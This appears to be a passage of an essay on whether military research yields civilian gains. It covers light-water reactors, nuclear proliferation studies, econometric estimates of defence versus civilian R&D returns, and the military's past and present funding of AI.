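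The main rivals to American light-water reactors came from Britain, France and Canada. Britain and France built gas-cooled reactors with graphite moderators, and Canada developed the Candu, which used heavy water. France hoped that Euratom, the European atomic energy organisation, would help spread its gas-cooled design across the continent. But in Europe the United States subsidised only types of reactor it had tested, which favoured Westinghouse and GE. European orders then reassured American buyers, and the rush of American orders encouraged the Europeans to stay with light water.

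Cowan's account of how light water won is persuasive, but his claim that it was inferior has weaker support. He relies partly on load factors, which measure a reactor's electricity output as a share of what it would produce if it always ran at full power. Heavy-water reactors did better than light-water ones on this measure up to 1987, and Britain's advanced gas-cooled reactors also performed well from the mid-1980s. Cowan acknowledges that the comparison doesn't allow for differences in regulation. When he averages the results within each country first, light water looks much better, though still worse than heavy water.

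Gillespie and colleagues give evidence on the other side. In the AEC's experiments and demonstration plants, light-water reactors were the cheapest and most reliable to run. The alternatives had serious trouble:

| Demonstration plant | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hallam, Nebraska | Graphite moderator, sodium coolant | Equipment failures; the AEC dropped the concept in 1964 |
| Fermi 1, Michigan | Fast breeder, sodium coolant | Partial core meltdown in 1966 |
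| Piqua, Ohio | Organic liquid as moderator and coolant | Long delays; the AEC stopped supporting the concept in 1963 |
| Carolinas-Virginia, South Carolina | Heavy water | Delays and operating problems |

These failures are evidence against most of the designs that the AEC tried. They are weaker evidence against the Canadian and British reactors, which engineers in those countries developed separately. The American trials also favored light-water reactors, which had already benefited from years of naval engineering, and one demonstration plant is little evidence of how good a design could become.

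Probably no one in the 1950s could have picked a clear winner, either. A review of AEC studies from 1954 put the cost of electricity at 6.4 mills (tenths of a cent) per kilowatt-hour for a boiling-water reactor, 6.5 for a fast breeder, 6.8 for pressurised water and 10.3 for a sodium-graphite reactor. Its author thought even the gap between the lowest and highest figures might fall within the margin of error. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, prominent critics of lock-in arguments, distinguish choices that look regrettable in hindsight from mistakes that people could have avoided with what they knew at the time. On these estimates, choosing light water was at worst regrettable in hindsight. To show that it was inferior even in hindsight, Cowan would have to know how well a rival would have performed after decades of similar investment.

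Rofer, a chemist who worked at Los Alamos, thinks a later choice did more damage. Milton Shaw, a protégé of Rickover, took over the AEC's reactor development in 1964. From about 1968 he concentrated its money on a sodium-cooled breeder reactor, which would make more fuel than it used. Other reactor designs lost their funding, and research into loss of coolant in light-water reactors shrank. Rofer argues that this research might have led to changes in time to prevent the meltdowns at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Fukushima in 2011. The argument is more plausible for Three Mile Island, where coolant escaped through a stuck valve. At Fukushima a tsunami cut the power to the cooling systems, whereas the AEC's researchers had mainly studied coolant loss from a broken pipe.

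### What civilians gained

Nuclear plants produced about 9 percent of the world's electricity in 2024, roughly half their peak share in the mid-1990s. They emit almost no carbon dioxide or soot while running. In 2013 Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen, climate scientists at Columbia University, estimated that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution and 64 billion tonnes of greenhouse gas emissions between 1971 and 2009. The estimate assumes that fossil fuels, mostly coal, would have produced the electricity instead. That is reasonable for most of the period, when wind and solar power were too expensive to replace nuclear power.

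Accidents have killed far fewer people than that. The worst, at Chernobyl in 1986, killed about thirty people within a few months. A group of United Nations agencies and governments later estimated that radiation might eventually kill up to 4,000 of the most heavily exposed people, and estimates that cover the rest of Europe are higher. At Fukushima, the evacuation killed many more people than radiation did. The Chernobyl reactor used graphite as its moderator, unlike American light-water reactors, and descended from Soviet reactors that made plutonium for bombs.

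Cost has limited nuclear power more than accidents have. Gillespie and colleagues calculate that American plants whose construction began in 1974–1975 cost 440 percent more, after inflation, than those begun in 1966–1967. They also give an average rise of 14 percent a year, which would compound to only about 185 percent over eight years, so the size of the increase is unclear. Even the smaller figure means costs almost tripled while the industry was gaining experience. If builders were learning, as Zimmerman found, other changes raised costs by more than learning reduced them.

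One of those changes was reactor size. A US Energy Information Administration study of reactor costs implies that doubling a reactor's size would cut the cost per kilowatt of capacity by about a third if construction took no longer. But a reactor twice the size took about 66 percent longer to build, and the delay added so much expense that the cost per kilowatt was about 25 percent higher overall. New safety rules also forced builders to change plants already under construction, especially after Three Mile Island.

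More recent projects have had similar trouble. Two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, which the government supported with loan guarantees, entered service in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late, and cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate. The military programme gave civilians a working reactor much sooner than they would otherwise have had one, but power companies ordered most of the American fleet before they could find out that such reactors were not cheap.

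### Atoms for Peace and India's bomb

Atoms for Peace began on 8 December 1953, when Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations that nuclear powers contribute material to an international agency, which would distribute it for peaceful uses. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Enduring Effects of Atoms for Peace*, American officials gave up their policy of secrecy largely because the Soviet Union would soon be able to offer nuclear help. They reasoned, in effect, that other countries would get the technology anyway and that it was better for them to get it from the United States.

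Within a year the United States had released hundreds of technical reports, begun training foreign scientists and signed cooperation agreements with more than two dozen countries. It promoted nuclear technology even where nobody had asked for it. In 1955, nearly two million people visited an American nuclear exhibition in New Delhi that featured a reactor diagram thirty feet high.

Homi Bhabha, the head of India's atomic energy programme, already wanted nuclear technology. Canada agreed to supply a research reactor, Cirus, and in 1955 the US Atomic Energy Commission sold India ten tons of heavy water for it. Cirus burned natural uranium, so India did not need foreign enrichment plants to fuel it. Like the wartime reactors at Hanford, it also produced plutonium. India built a separate plant to extract the plutonium from the used fuel, and in 1974 it exploded a nuclear device, which it described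 as peaceful.

American officials had some warning. In September 1955 the physicist Isidor Rabi, who chaired an AEC advisory committee, told the State Department that without effective international controls even a country like India would start making weapons once it had plutonium. Bhabha had also asked for technical information about the effects of nuclear explosions, which the United States refused to give. Yet the Arms Control Association writes that officials never suspected Bhabha of trying to build a bomb. It blames their overconfidence and loose enforcement of American rules, which ordinarily required countries to return used fuel and accept inspections.

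### Does civilian nuclear help spread weapons?

India might be an exception, so political scientists have looked for a general pattern. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, analysed more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they also faced a security threat. This was true even of help that seems harmless, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors. Fuhrmann concludes that any form of nuclear assistance can be misused.

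Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, disagrees about the overall risk from nuclear power. He counts 28 countries that built or began building power reactors and did not pursue nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2009, including Japan, Sweden and Ukraine. Seventeen countries pursued weapons after 1954, but only five of them (Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan) started an energy programme first. Of those five, only Argentina had a working power reactor before it began pursuing weapons, and scholars dispute whether it wanted a bomb. Using statistical tests, Miller also finds that countries with energy programmes were not significantly more likely to seek weapons, or to succeed if they tried.

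Miller accepts that a power programme makes a bomb technically easier to build, but argues that it also creates two political obstacles. Intelligence agencies can watch the reactors and foreign suppliers, and sanctions can cut off the trade that the country's power stations depend on. A government that wants a bomb may do better to work in secret. Israel, which had no energy programme, built a reactor with French help. American analysts underestimated Iraq's progress in the 1980s partly because they expected Iraq to need a foreign power reactor, while it was secretly acquiring the technology to enrich uranium.

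The two findings may be compatible, because Fuhrmann counts cooperation agreements, which include training and research reactors, whereas Miller counts countries that were building or running power stations. Cirus was a research reactor and never supplied electricity to the grid. Help with reactors like it could raise the risk of weapons even if power stations do not.

Each study also has a weakness. A government that already wants a bomb has good reason to seek civilian agreements, so some of Fuhrmann's pattern may reflect the recipients' intentions rather than the effect of the help. The security threats that strengthen the pattern are also a reason to want a bomb. Miller has only seventeen weapons programmes to study after 1954, so a statistical test could easily miss a moderate effect.

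By Miller's argument, light-water reactors also have an advantage that electricity costs don't reflect, because they give suppliers more control. They can produce plutonium, but a country that runs them must either import enriched fuel or build an enrichment plant, which attracts suspicion. In 2017 only twelve countries made fuel rods for light-water reactors, while 31 had working nuclear power programmes. Heavy-water reactors such as the Candu can run on natural uranium, so they leave suppliers with less control.

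Atoms for Peace also helped create the system for monitoring these programmes. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which grew out of Eisenhower's proposal, opened in 1957. Its *safeguards* are checks that nobody is diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. A government declares what material it holds and where. Inspectors compare the records with their own measurements, and use seals and cameras to check whether anyone has moved material between visits. The Arms Control Association credits Atoms for Peace with the idea of safeguards and with the norm against spreading nuclear weapons, which later became law through the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It also says these tools helped detect and stop diversions in Argentina, Brazil, South Korea and Taiwan.

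This defence of the programme is fair but incomplete. The early safeguards were looser than the planners had intended, and inspectors who visit only declared sites can miss secret ones, as they did in Iraq. Governments tightened the rules after such failures. From 1978 the United States would export nuclear technology only to countries that accepted safeguards on all their nuclear facilities. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries formed after India's test, adopted the same condition in 1992. In 1997 the IAEA approved an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access in countries that sign it.

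The restraints Miller describes therefore depend on suppliers who are willing to enforce them. According to a policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center, based on his article, the United States is losing this influence as its nuclear industry declines. A buyer the United States turns away can ask China, France, Russia or South Korea, the other main exporters of reactors.

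## How large are the civilian gains from military research?

The computer, the jet airliner and nuclear power show that military money can lead to valuable civilian technology, but not how much civilians gain from a typical dollar of it. In 2016 the US government spent $78.1 billion on defence research and development (R&D), about 57 percent of all its R&D spending, according to Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* Economists have produced several careful estimates of the civilian return, which at first appear to disagree.

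### Why famous inventions cannot settle the question

A list of inventions leaves out the failures. Few people remember the Army's Micromodule programme, which lost to the integrated circuit, or the wartime attempt to make penicillin synthetically. Suppose a government pays for ten projects at $1 billion each, and only one leads to a civilian product, worth $5 billion. A list of successes would show a net gain of $4 billion, but civilians would have got back only half of the $10 billion spent.

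Such lists also omit what the money and people would otherwise have produced. If engineers are scarce, more defence research may take them away from companies, so that private research falls as public research rises. Economists call this *crowding out*. The opposite, *crowding in*, happens when public research money leads firms to spend more of their own money on research. Moretti and colleagues give several reasons why this might happen. Public money can pay for a laboratory that a firm also uses for civilian products, discoveries can spread to other firms in the industry, and a grant can help a company that has trouble borrowing.

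Comparisons of military budgets with economic growth have not settled the question either. Schmid (2017), in *The Diffusion of Military Technology*, cites five studies that link defence spending to faster growth and six that conclude the opposite. Cause and effect are hard to separate because a growing country can afford more weapons, while a war can both raise military spending and damage the economy. The better studies therefore look for changes in research funding that had little to do with the economic prospects of a place or industry.

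### The research boom of the Second World War

Before 1940, the US government paid for very little research outside agriculture. In June 1940, Vannevar Bush, an engineer and president of the Carnegie Institution, persuaded President Roosevelt to pay universities and companies to work on military problems. The resulting agency, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), signed 2,254 contracts with 461 contractors, worth more than $9 billion in 2022 prices. At the height of the war, the government funded the research behind nearly one in eight American patents.

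Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, used the OSRD's archives to study what happened afterwards in the places it had funded. They divided the country into clusters, each covering one field of technology in one county. For each cluster, they calculated the share of patents from 1941 to 1948 that came from OSRD research and tracked patenting from 1930 to 1970.

Before the war, clusters that later received a lot of OSRD money were growing no faster than the others. By 1970, the most heavily funded clusters produced 40 to 50 percent more patents a year than clusters with no OSRD patents. Among clusters with some OSRD patents, doubling the OSRD share was associated with about 20 percent more patents by 1960 and 30 percent more by 1970.

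Middlesex County, Massachusetts, where MIT ran the main radar laboratory, is an extreme case. OSRD research accounted for almost half of the county's communications patents from 1941 to 1948. Communications patenting there rose nearly thirtyfold during the war and then fell back to its prewar level. By 1965 it was more than ten times that level.

These comparisons would be misleading if the agency had picked places and technologies that were about to boom anyway. Gross and Sampat argue that it chose projects mainly for their value in winning the war. For example, it put the atomic bomb ahead of advanced rockets because it regarded rockets as weapons for later wars. It also looked for the best researchers, who were often in places that already produced many inventions. But the similar trends before 1940 suggest that invention was not yet growing faster in those places than elsewhere.

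The lasting growth came mainly from an increase in the number of companies doing research in these clusters. Local firms moved into the funded fields, firms from other counties began to do research there, and new firms appeared. Economists call this concentration *agglomeration*. Companies benefit from being close to skilled workers, suppliers and one another's ideas, so a place with a head start tends to attract more companies. Wartime contractors and patents that cited OSRD inventions were not the main sources of the growth. Continued government funding doesn't explain it either, since the effect was similar in clusters with high and low shares of government-funded patents after the war. The effect was about twice as large in counties with a leading university.

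The figure of 40 to 50 percent measures a gap between places, not a national gain. Some inventive work may have moved from one place to another, and patenting declined after the war in clusters that had received only a little OSRD money. The whole effect came from the 5 percent of counties that had patented most in the 1930s, which gives governments little reason to hope they can create a technology centre where none exists.

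Gross and Sampat looked for a national gain by comparing the United States with Britain and France. In the fields that the OSRD had funded most heavily, patenting rose over 50 percent more in the United States after the war than in the other two countries. The comparison accounts for wartime damage that held back all fields equally, but it would overstate the gain if the war had especially harmed British and French electronics.

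The OSRD was also an unusual military research organisation. Bush and other civilian scientists ran it, it worked largely through universities and companies, and many of its contracts let the contractors keep their patents. It also began when the United States had almost no publicly funded research system. Gross and Sampat hesitate to apply their results to the present, when research is much larger and more international.

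### Does defence research displace private research?

Moretti and his co-authors looked at more ordinary times to see whether firms spent more or less of their own money on research after the government increased its funding. They compared 26 industries across the countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, over 23 years, and followed individual French firms from 1980 to 2015.

The difficulty is that governments don't hand out research money at random. A ministry may favour an industry that is about to grow, in which case private research would have risen anyway, or it may prop up one in decline. To get round this, the economists used an *instrumental variable*, something that changes public funding but should have no other connection with what firms decide to spend. Their instrument is predicted defence R&D, which they construct in two steps:

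1. They take each industry's usual share of the country's defence R&D and hold it fixed.
2. They multiply that share by the national defence R&D budget as it changes from year to year.

Suppose aerospace usually gets 40 percent of a country's military research budget and textiles get 1 percent. If that budget rises by $1 billion after a terrorist attack, aerospace is predicted to get $400 million more and textiles $10 million more. The attack had nothing to do with either industry's commercial prospects, so if private research then rises much more in aerospace than in textiles, public money is the likely reason.

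One weakness of this method is that a country at war also orders more aircraft, and firms may do more research because they expect to sell more. The economists control for each industry's output, which should remove part of this effect but perhaps not all of it.

In the published version of their study, Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025) report that a 10 percent increase in government-funded R&D leads firms to raise their own R&D by 5 to 6 percent, an effect known as crowding in. Private R&D also rises in the same industry in other countries. When an American military programme funds chemical research, for instance, private chemical research in Germany tends to increase.

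The American aerospace industry received $3,026 million in defence R&D funding in 2002. In the 2020 revision of their working paper, Moretti and colleagues estimate that this led companies to spend another $1,948 million of their own, or about 64 cents for each public dollar.

The estimate for a 10 percent increase is more reliable than the one for the whole budget, because the study measures how firms respond when funding rises or falls, and no country in it abolished defence research. The figures have also changed between versions. The London School of Economics published a summary of earlier results in which a 10 percent increase in defence R&D raised private R&D by 4 percent, and the aerospace figure was $1,632 million. The direction of the effect stayed the same, but its size depends noticeably on how the economists set up the calculation.

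More private research benefits civilians only if it produces useful results, so the study also estimated the effect of defence R&D on *total factor productivity*, or output per combined unit of labour and capital. If defence R&D rises by one percentage point of an industry's value added (its sales minus the cost of the materials and services it buys), annual productivity growth rises from about 0.98 to 1.06 percent. This means each extra dollar of defence R&D adds roughly 8 cents a year to the industry's output. The estimate excludes benefits to other industries, and the corresponding estimates for French firms are too imprecise to confirm it.

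The effect on the whole economy is small. American defence R&D grew by a third between 2001 and 2004, after the September 11 attacks. In their working paper, the economists estimate that this raised annual productivity growth by 0.005 percentage points. That is about $500 million of additional output for each year of faster growth in a $10 trillion economy, roughly the size of America's at the time. They describe the effect as "significant but not overwhelming" and caution that they did not compare defence R&D with other kinds of public research.

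### Defence and civilian research compared

Fieldhouse and Mertens made that comparison in *The Returns to Government R&D* (2023) and revised their results in December 2025. They collected the R&D budgets Congress approved from 1947 to 2019 for the Defense Department, the Energy Department, NASA, the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation. They counted the Energy Department's nuclear weapons and naval reactor work as defence.

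Fieldhouse and Mertens found 257 large changes in these budgets and read presidential speeches, committee reports and newspapers to learn the reason for each. They set aside 46 made in response to the state of the economy, such as the extra medical research money in the 2009 stimulus package. The rest had other motives, such as catching up with Soviet missiles or fighting cancer. They then tracked the economy for 15 years after each change, allowing for earlier trends in productivity, research and the stock market.

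Productivity changed little for several years after an increase in nondefence R&D, then rose slowly. An increase large enough to add 1 percent to the government's stock of R&D eventually raised business productivity by about 0.2 percent. The stock is the accumulated value of past research, minus an allowance for knowledge that has gone out of date. Patents and new doctorates in science and engineering also increased.

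Part of the 0.2 percent came from roads, schools and other public works, which also expanded. Without them, the effect of the research itself was about 0.11 percent. The government's R&D stock is worth about 6 percent of annual output (GDP), so adding 1 percent to it costs about 0.06 percent of GDP. Dividing the gain by the cost gives

0.11 ÷ 0.06 ≈ 1.8

or a return of roughly 180 percent a year. Across their main calculations, Fieldhouse and Mertens get between 140 and 210 percent. On these figures, each dollar of nondefence research in the stock adds between $1.40 and $2.10 to GDP every year.

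This return is less fantastic than it sounds, because research loses value quickly. Official statisticians assume that the stock of research shrinks by about 16 percent a year, so the government must keep spending to maintain it. In today's money, each dollar spent is worth *ρ* ÷ (*r* + *δ*), where *ρ* is the yearly return, *r* is the interest rate used to discount future gains and *δ* is the rate at which research loses value. With a return of 171 percent, an interest rate of 7 percent and a loss of 16 percent, each dollar is worth 1.71 ÷ 0.23, or about $7.43, which is still a very good investment.

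The results for defence R&D are inconclusive. In the main estimates, productivity rises between two and eight years after an increase in funding, but by the end of the 15 years it is lower than it would otherwise have been, though the fall is generally not statistically significant. Fieldhouse and Mertens also use both kinds of budget change to estimate the effects of defence and nondefence R&D together. Their best estimate is 0.10 for nondefence R&D and slightly below zero for defence R&D, with a plausible range for defence of −0.27 to 0.40. Defence research could therefore be up to four times as productive as the best estimate for nondefence research, or it could reduce productivity. These results are weak evidence that defence research brings no civilian benefit, but they do not support the claim that its benefits are large.

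Private research followed a similar course. For each dollar of the peak increase in the stock of defence R&D, the stock of private R&D was up to 85 cents higher after about five years, but later fell to as much as 88 cents below where it would otherwise have been. After an increase in nondefence R&D, private R&D rose by at most 20 cents per dollar. The high return on nondefence research therefore does not depend on companies adding much of their own money.

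The distinction between "defence" and "nondefence" research is also less clear than the labels suggest. NASA accounts for the largest part of the nondefence increases, and Congress created it in response to Sputnik, the first Soviet satellite. When Fieldhouse and Mertens leave NASA out, the estimated return is about the same but much less certain. Much of the best evidence for the returns to civilian research therefore comes from spending prompted by Cold War rivalry. However, NASA was a civilian agency and had a programme for passing its technology on to companies.

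### How these results fit together

The studies measure different things over different lengths of time:

| Study | Research funded | What it measured | How long after the funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross and Sampat | American war research, 1940–1945 | Patents in particular places and fields | About 25 years |
| Moretti and colleagues | Public R&D, using changes in defence budgets | Firms' own R&D, and productivity | About one year for firms' R&D |
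| Fieldhouse and Mertens | American federal R&D since 1947 | Productivity of all businesses | Up to 15 years |

Timing explains much of the apparent conflict over private research. Moretti and his co-authors look at what firms do soon after public funding changes, and Fieldhouse and Mertens also find crowding in during those early years. Their estimate of up to 85 cents per dollar is close to the 64 cents for American aerospace. The effect reverses later, when the defence budget usually falls again. A firm that hired engineers to work alongside a missile programme may have less use for them once the programme ends.

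Fifteen years may also be too short to see the benefits. Ruttan found that military inventions took roughly fifteen to thirty years to become commercially viable, so a good part of the gain could come after the period Fieldhouse and Mertens measure. Their data begin after the war, and they acknowledge that wartime research could explain some of the rapid productivity growth of the 1950s, which would fit what Gross and Sampat found.

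The studies also differ in how much of the economy they cover. If a military build-up makes engineers more expensive for everyone, a comparison between aerospace and textiles will miss much of the harm, because it affects both industries. National figures include that cost and the benefits that spread to distant industries, but so many other things affect national productivity that a modest gain is hard to detect.

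Civilian gains also depend on the kind of research. Of each additional dollar of defence R&D, up to 66 cents went into development, such as turning a known design into a working weapon. Of each additional nondefence dollar, up to 32 cents went into basic research, which seeks general knowledge that more people can use. Applied research can also produce civilian gains, as the OSRD's mostly applied work did. But the OSRD worked on new technologies with many possible uses, such as microwave radar, while much defence development since then has gone into improving particular weapons.

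However, the economists Juan Antolin-Diaz and Paolo Surico, whose 2025 work Fieldhouse and Mertens discuss, found that increases in military spending raised American output and productivity in the long run. They attribute this to a rise in the share of government spending that went to research. Their study covered all military spending, including weapons purchases, so it does not give a separate return on defence R&D. Even so, their finding is a good reason not to treat the inconclusive result as evidence of no effect.

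### Secrecy and the choice of topics

Fieldhouse and Mertens suggest secrecy as one reason defence research might benefit civilians less. Daniel Gross studied the effects of secrecy directly in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (2023). During the Second World War, the US patent office issued secrecy orders on more than 11,000 patent applications, many in fields such as radar and synthetic materials. An order stopped the office from examining the application and barred the inventor from disclosing the invention.

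The government lifted nearly all the orders when the war ended, but firms that had received them shifted their patenting away from the affected fields until at least 1960. The orders also held back commercial use of the inventions and later work that built on them. They did seem to keep sensitive technology out of public view, as intended, so governments face a trade-off between secrecy and innovation.

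Secrecy does not always seem to be this damaging. Schmid studied patents belonging to organisations that serve the armed forces, using citations in later patents as a sign that other inventors had built on the technology. After allowing for other influences, he found no significant difference between military and civilian technologies in how readily they spread. It also made no significant difference whether a company or a government agency owned the military patent. Most scholars have expected inventions by military contractors to spread less than others. They point to classification, export controls, and performance requirements that make products too expensive for civilian buyers, and they argue that complicated accounting rules keep ordinary companies out of defence work.

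Schmid's result and Gross's are compatible. Other inventors can cite a patent only after it is published, so Schmid's comparison omits inventions that remain secret. His finding suggests that military technology is not inherently less useful to others once they can read about it. The transistor and the stored-program computer are consistent with this, since both spread quickly after the armed forces allowed publication.

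Another explanation concerns who chooses what to work on. The US Air Force gives research grants to small companies through competitions, and traditionally it specified the technology it wanted, often in great detail. In 2018 it also began holding "open" competitions, in which companies could propose anything that might be useful to the Air Force. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2021) compared companies that narrowly won a grant with companies that narrowly missed one. These companies had almost the same scores, so any large difference in their later outcomes probably came from the grant.

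Winning an open competition made a company more likely to attract venture capital and to have the military adopt its technology. Winning a traditional one had no measurable effect on either outcome, though it made the company more likely to win further grants of the same kind. Some firms seem to have become specialists in meeting the Air Force's specifications. The open competitions also attracted companies that had not worked with the military before, so part of their advantage may come from which companies applied. Venture capital shows only that investors expect a company to succeed, so it is too early to know how much civilians will gain.

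### Is military funding a good way to get civilian technology?

The size of the civilian gains depends on what military research is compared with. Compared with no public research at all, it probably brings civilians some benefit. Firms respond by doing more research of their own, at least for some years, and the wartime programme had effects that lasted for decades. The first premise of the case for trusted actors is that military research has brought large civilian benefits. This is therefore reasonable for the 1940s, but for the decades since, it rests more on a few famous inventions than on measured gains.

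The evidence favours civilian research over defence research when a government could spend the same money on either. The estimated return on nondefence R&D is high and fairly consistent, whereas nobody has shown a comparable return on defence R&D. The study of OECD industries implies a return of roughly 8 cents a year per dollar of defence R&D, far below the $1.40 estimated for nondefence R&D. The two figures are not strictly comparable because the lower one omits benefits outside the industry, but those benefits would have to be many times larger than the measured ones to make up the difference.

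Supporters of military research can reply that the same money would not have been available for civilian research. Bush proposed a large civilian research agency in 1945, but Congress did not create the National Science Foundation until 1950 and then gave it a small budget. By then the Navy and other agencies had taken over many of the OSRD's contracts. Voters who would not pay for a civilian computer network might well pay for one that the Defense Department said it needed. Fieldhouse and Mertens also find little sign that increases in defence R&D take money from civilian agencies, and nondefence R&D usually rose as well.

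This is a fair point about Cold War politics, but it does not make military funding the better choice. Fear of a rival can also persuade a legislature to pay for civilian research, as it did when the United States created NASA. When a government needs a weapon for military reasons, it can increase the civilian benefits by publishing what it safely can, working with universities and letting companies propose their own ideas. But if a weapons programme is not worth its cost on military grounds, the civilian products it might produce are unlikely to justify it.

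## Does the military still lead new technology, including AI?

In his 2006 history, Ruttan thought the pattern he had described was ending, and that defence research and purchasing were unlikely to produce important new general-purpose technologies over the next several decades. AI is the obvious test of that forecast. The armed forces paid for much of the early AI research, but companies now spend far more on AI than the Pentagon does and build the leading models.

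### Why Ruttan expected the pattern to end

Several of Ruttan's reasons came from the end of the Cold War. In 1993 the Defense Department stopped trying to keep rival contractors in business for each type of weapon. Mergers then reduced the number of contractors with sales above $1 billion from fifteen to four in three years. Defence purchasing also fell to less than half its 1985 peak. With no great-power war in prospect, military agencies had less reason to invest for the long term and turned to short-term tactical needs. Ruttan doubted that officials like Rickover and Licklider could still get the large, flexible budgets those two had used.

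Ruttan didn't expect companies to fill the gap. Private investors rarely wait ten or twenty years for a return, and a firm that invents something radically new usually captures only a small part of the benefit. He did have high hopes for biotechnology, which foundations and civilian agencies had supported for more than thirty years before companies moved in. Apart from that, he predicted incremental improvements and slower productivity growth unless governments spent much more on commercial technology.

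The Pentagon's share of world research had already shrunk greatly. *The Global Research and Development Landscape* (Sargent and Gallo, 2021), written for the US Congress, gives the figures in the first three rows of this table. The last row is their product.

| Share of R&D spending | 1960 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| United States, as a share of the world | 69% | 30% |
| Federal government, as a share of the United States | 65% | 21% |
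| Defence, as a share of the federal government | 81% | 49% |
| US defence, as a share of the world | 36% | 3.1% |

Federal R&D spending more than doubled after inflation over this period, but American companies increased theirs more than fifteenfold, and other countries caught up. Part of the fall in the defence share comes from a 2017 change in definition that excluded some late-stage development.

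### What the armed forces paid for in AI

In 1958 the US Navy showed reporters the perceptron, a program that learned to tell apart cards marked on the left and on the right. Its inventor, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt, worked at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory with money from the Office of Naval Research. A perceptron multiplies each input *x* by a weight *w*, adds up the results and answers "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold *θ*:

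*w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + … + *w*<sub>n</sub>*x*<sub>n</sub> > *θ*

After a wrong answer, the program adjusts the weights of the inputs that contributed to it, moving the total towards the right answer. Today's neural networks also learn by adjusting weights, but they have many layers and up to trillions of weights. A single-layer perceptron can't learn some simple rules, such as "one or the other but not both". Interest faded after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert analysed these limits in a 1969 book.

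From the early 1960s, ARPA's computing office, which also paid for ARPANET, was the main American sponsor of AI. It gave large, loosely defined grants to a few centres, including MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. It also funded Shakey, a robot at the Stanford Research Institute that planned its own route around a room. To guide Shakey, its designers invented A*, a method for finding short paths that programmers still use in navigation software and video games.

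This freedom did not last. In 1969 Congress required defence research to relate directly to a military function, and in the 1970s ARPA, by then renamed DARPA, cut back AI projects that had disappointed it. Ruttan admits that if he had been writing in the mid-1970s, he would have seen little commercial potential in this research.

DARPA returned to AI on a larger scale in 1983 with the Strategic Computing programme, partly because Japan had announced an ambitious computing project. Over ten years the programme spent about $1 billion on chips, parallel computers and AI software. DARPA promised the Army a driverless vehicle, Air Force pilots an electronic assistant and the Navy a battle-management system. The programme never came close to general machine intelligence, and its driverless vehicle could follow roads only slowly. But it helped pay for research at Carnegie Mellon, where a small neural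 network learned to steer a van in the late 1980s.

In 2004 DARPA offered a $1 million prize to the team whose driverless vehicle could finish a 142-mile course through the Mojave Desert fastest. No vehicle got further than about seven miles. The next year five vehicles completed a 132-mile course, and a Stanford team led by Sebastian Thrun won $2 million. Thrun later started Google's self-driving car project, which became Waymo, and hired engineers from the rival teams. As with the SAGE programmers, much of the knowledge reached industry when people changed jobs.

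Military money kept AI research going through long periods when it had few commercial uses, but the payoff took longer than the fifteen to thirty years Ruttan found for his other cases. The commercial boom in neural networks came more than half a century after the perceptron. Non-military sponsors also helped during that time. Canadian public funding, for example, supported some of the researchers who kept working on neural networks when others had given up.

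### How companies took the lead

In 2012, three researchers at the University of Toronto won an image-recognition contest with a neural network trained on two graphics processors made for video games. This breakthrough persuaded most of the field that neural networks worked. Google soon hired all three researchers, and in 2017 a team at the company published the transformer, the design behind most current language models. Consumers, advertisers and gamers had paid for much of the hardware and data that these advances needed.

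Four technology companies together now invest far more than the Pentagon budgets for research, development and testing. In 2025 Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta made capital investments of roughly $400 billion, mostly in data centres. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Department of Defense, total obligational authority for research, development, test, and evaluation* gives the Pentagon's preliminary total for that fiscal year as $141.4 billion. Only $89.2 billion of this counts as R&D under the official definition, and $2.5 billion was for basic research.

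These totals are not directly comparable, because the companies' data centres also serve ordinary cloud customers and the Pentagon's budget covers every kind of weapon. The Pentagon requested $1.8 billion specifically for AI research, development and testing in 2024, according to *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (Widder, Gururaja and Suchman, 2024). In advanced computing and software, venture capital investment in 2023 was about 4.5 times the Pentagon's, according to *Defensive measures*, by the consultancy McKinsey.

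The armed forces now buy much of their AI from companies that developed it for other customers, an example of spin-on. A company trains a general model with commercial money, and the military then installs it on secure networks, connects it to military data and tests it on military tasks. In 2017 the Pentagon set up Project Maven to use computer vision to find objects in drone footage, and Google was one of the contractors. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. According to FedScoop, the Pentagon is adding commercial models to battle management, threat detection and logistics.

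A $200 million contract is modest for companies of this size, so they can refuse it or set conditions. Google did not renew its Maven contract after employees protested in 2018, and Anthropic later clashed with the Pentagon over the terms for military use of its models. The early makers of integrated circuits would have found it much harder to refuse, because the government bought everything they sold.

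The armed forces may want commercial AI but not have the money to buy it. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the national security agencies to adopt AI faster. Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon’s AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, points out that military commands mostly buy such software with money from the accounts that also fund training and maintenance, and that the war with Iran had drained those accounts. Newer, investor-backed defence companies still receive less than 1 percent of Pentagon contract spending. Lackey works for one of these companies, which sells planning software to the military, and acknowledges its commercial interest in the subject.

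The Pentagon has also asked for far more computing power of its own. Its *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) includes $46 billion for "sovereign" AI infrastructure. The money would go mainly towards government-owned data centres, which would replace processors that different offices bought separately. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* describes a similar plan. The $46 billion and $30 billion figures probably overlap, since officials describe both in almost the same words.

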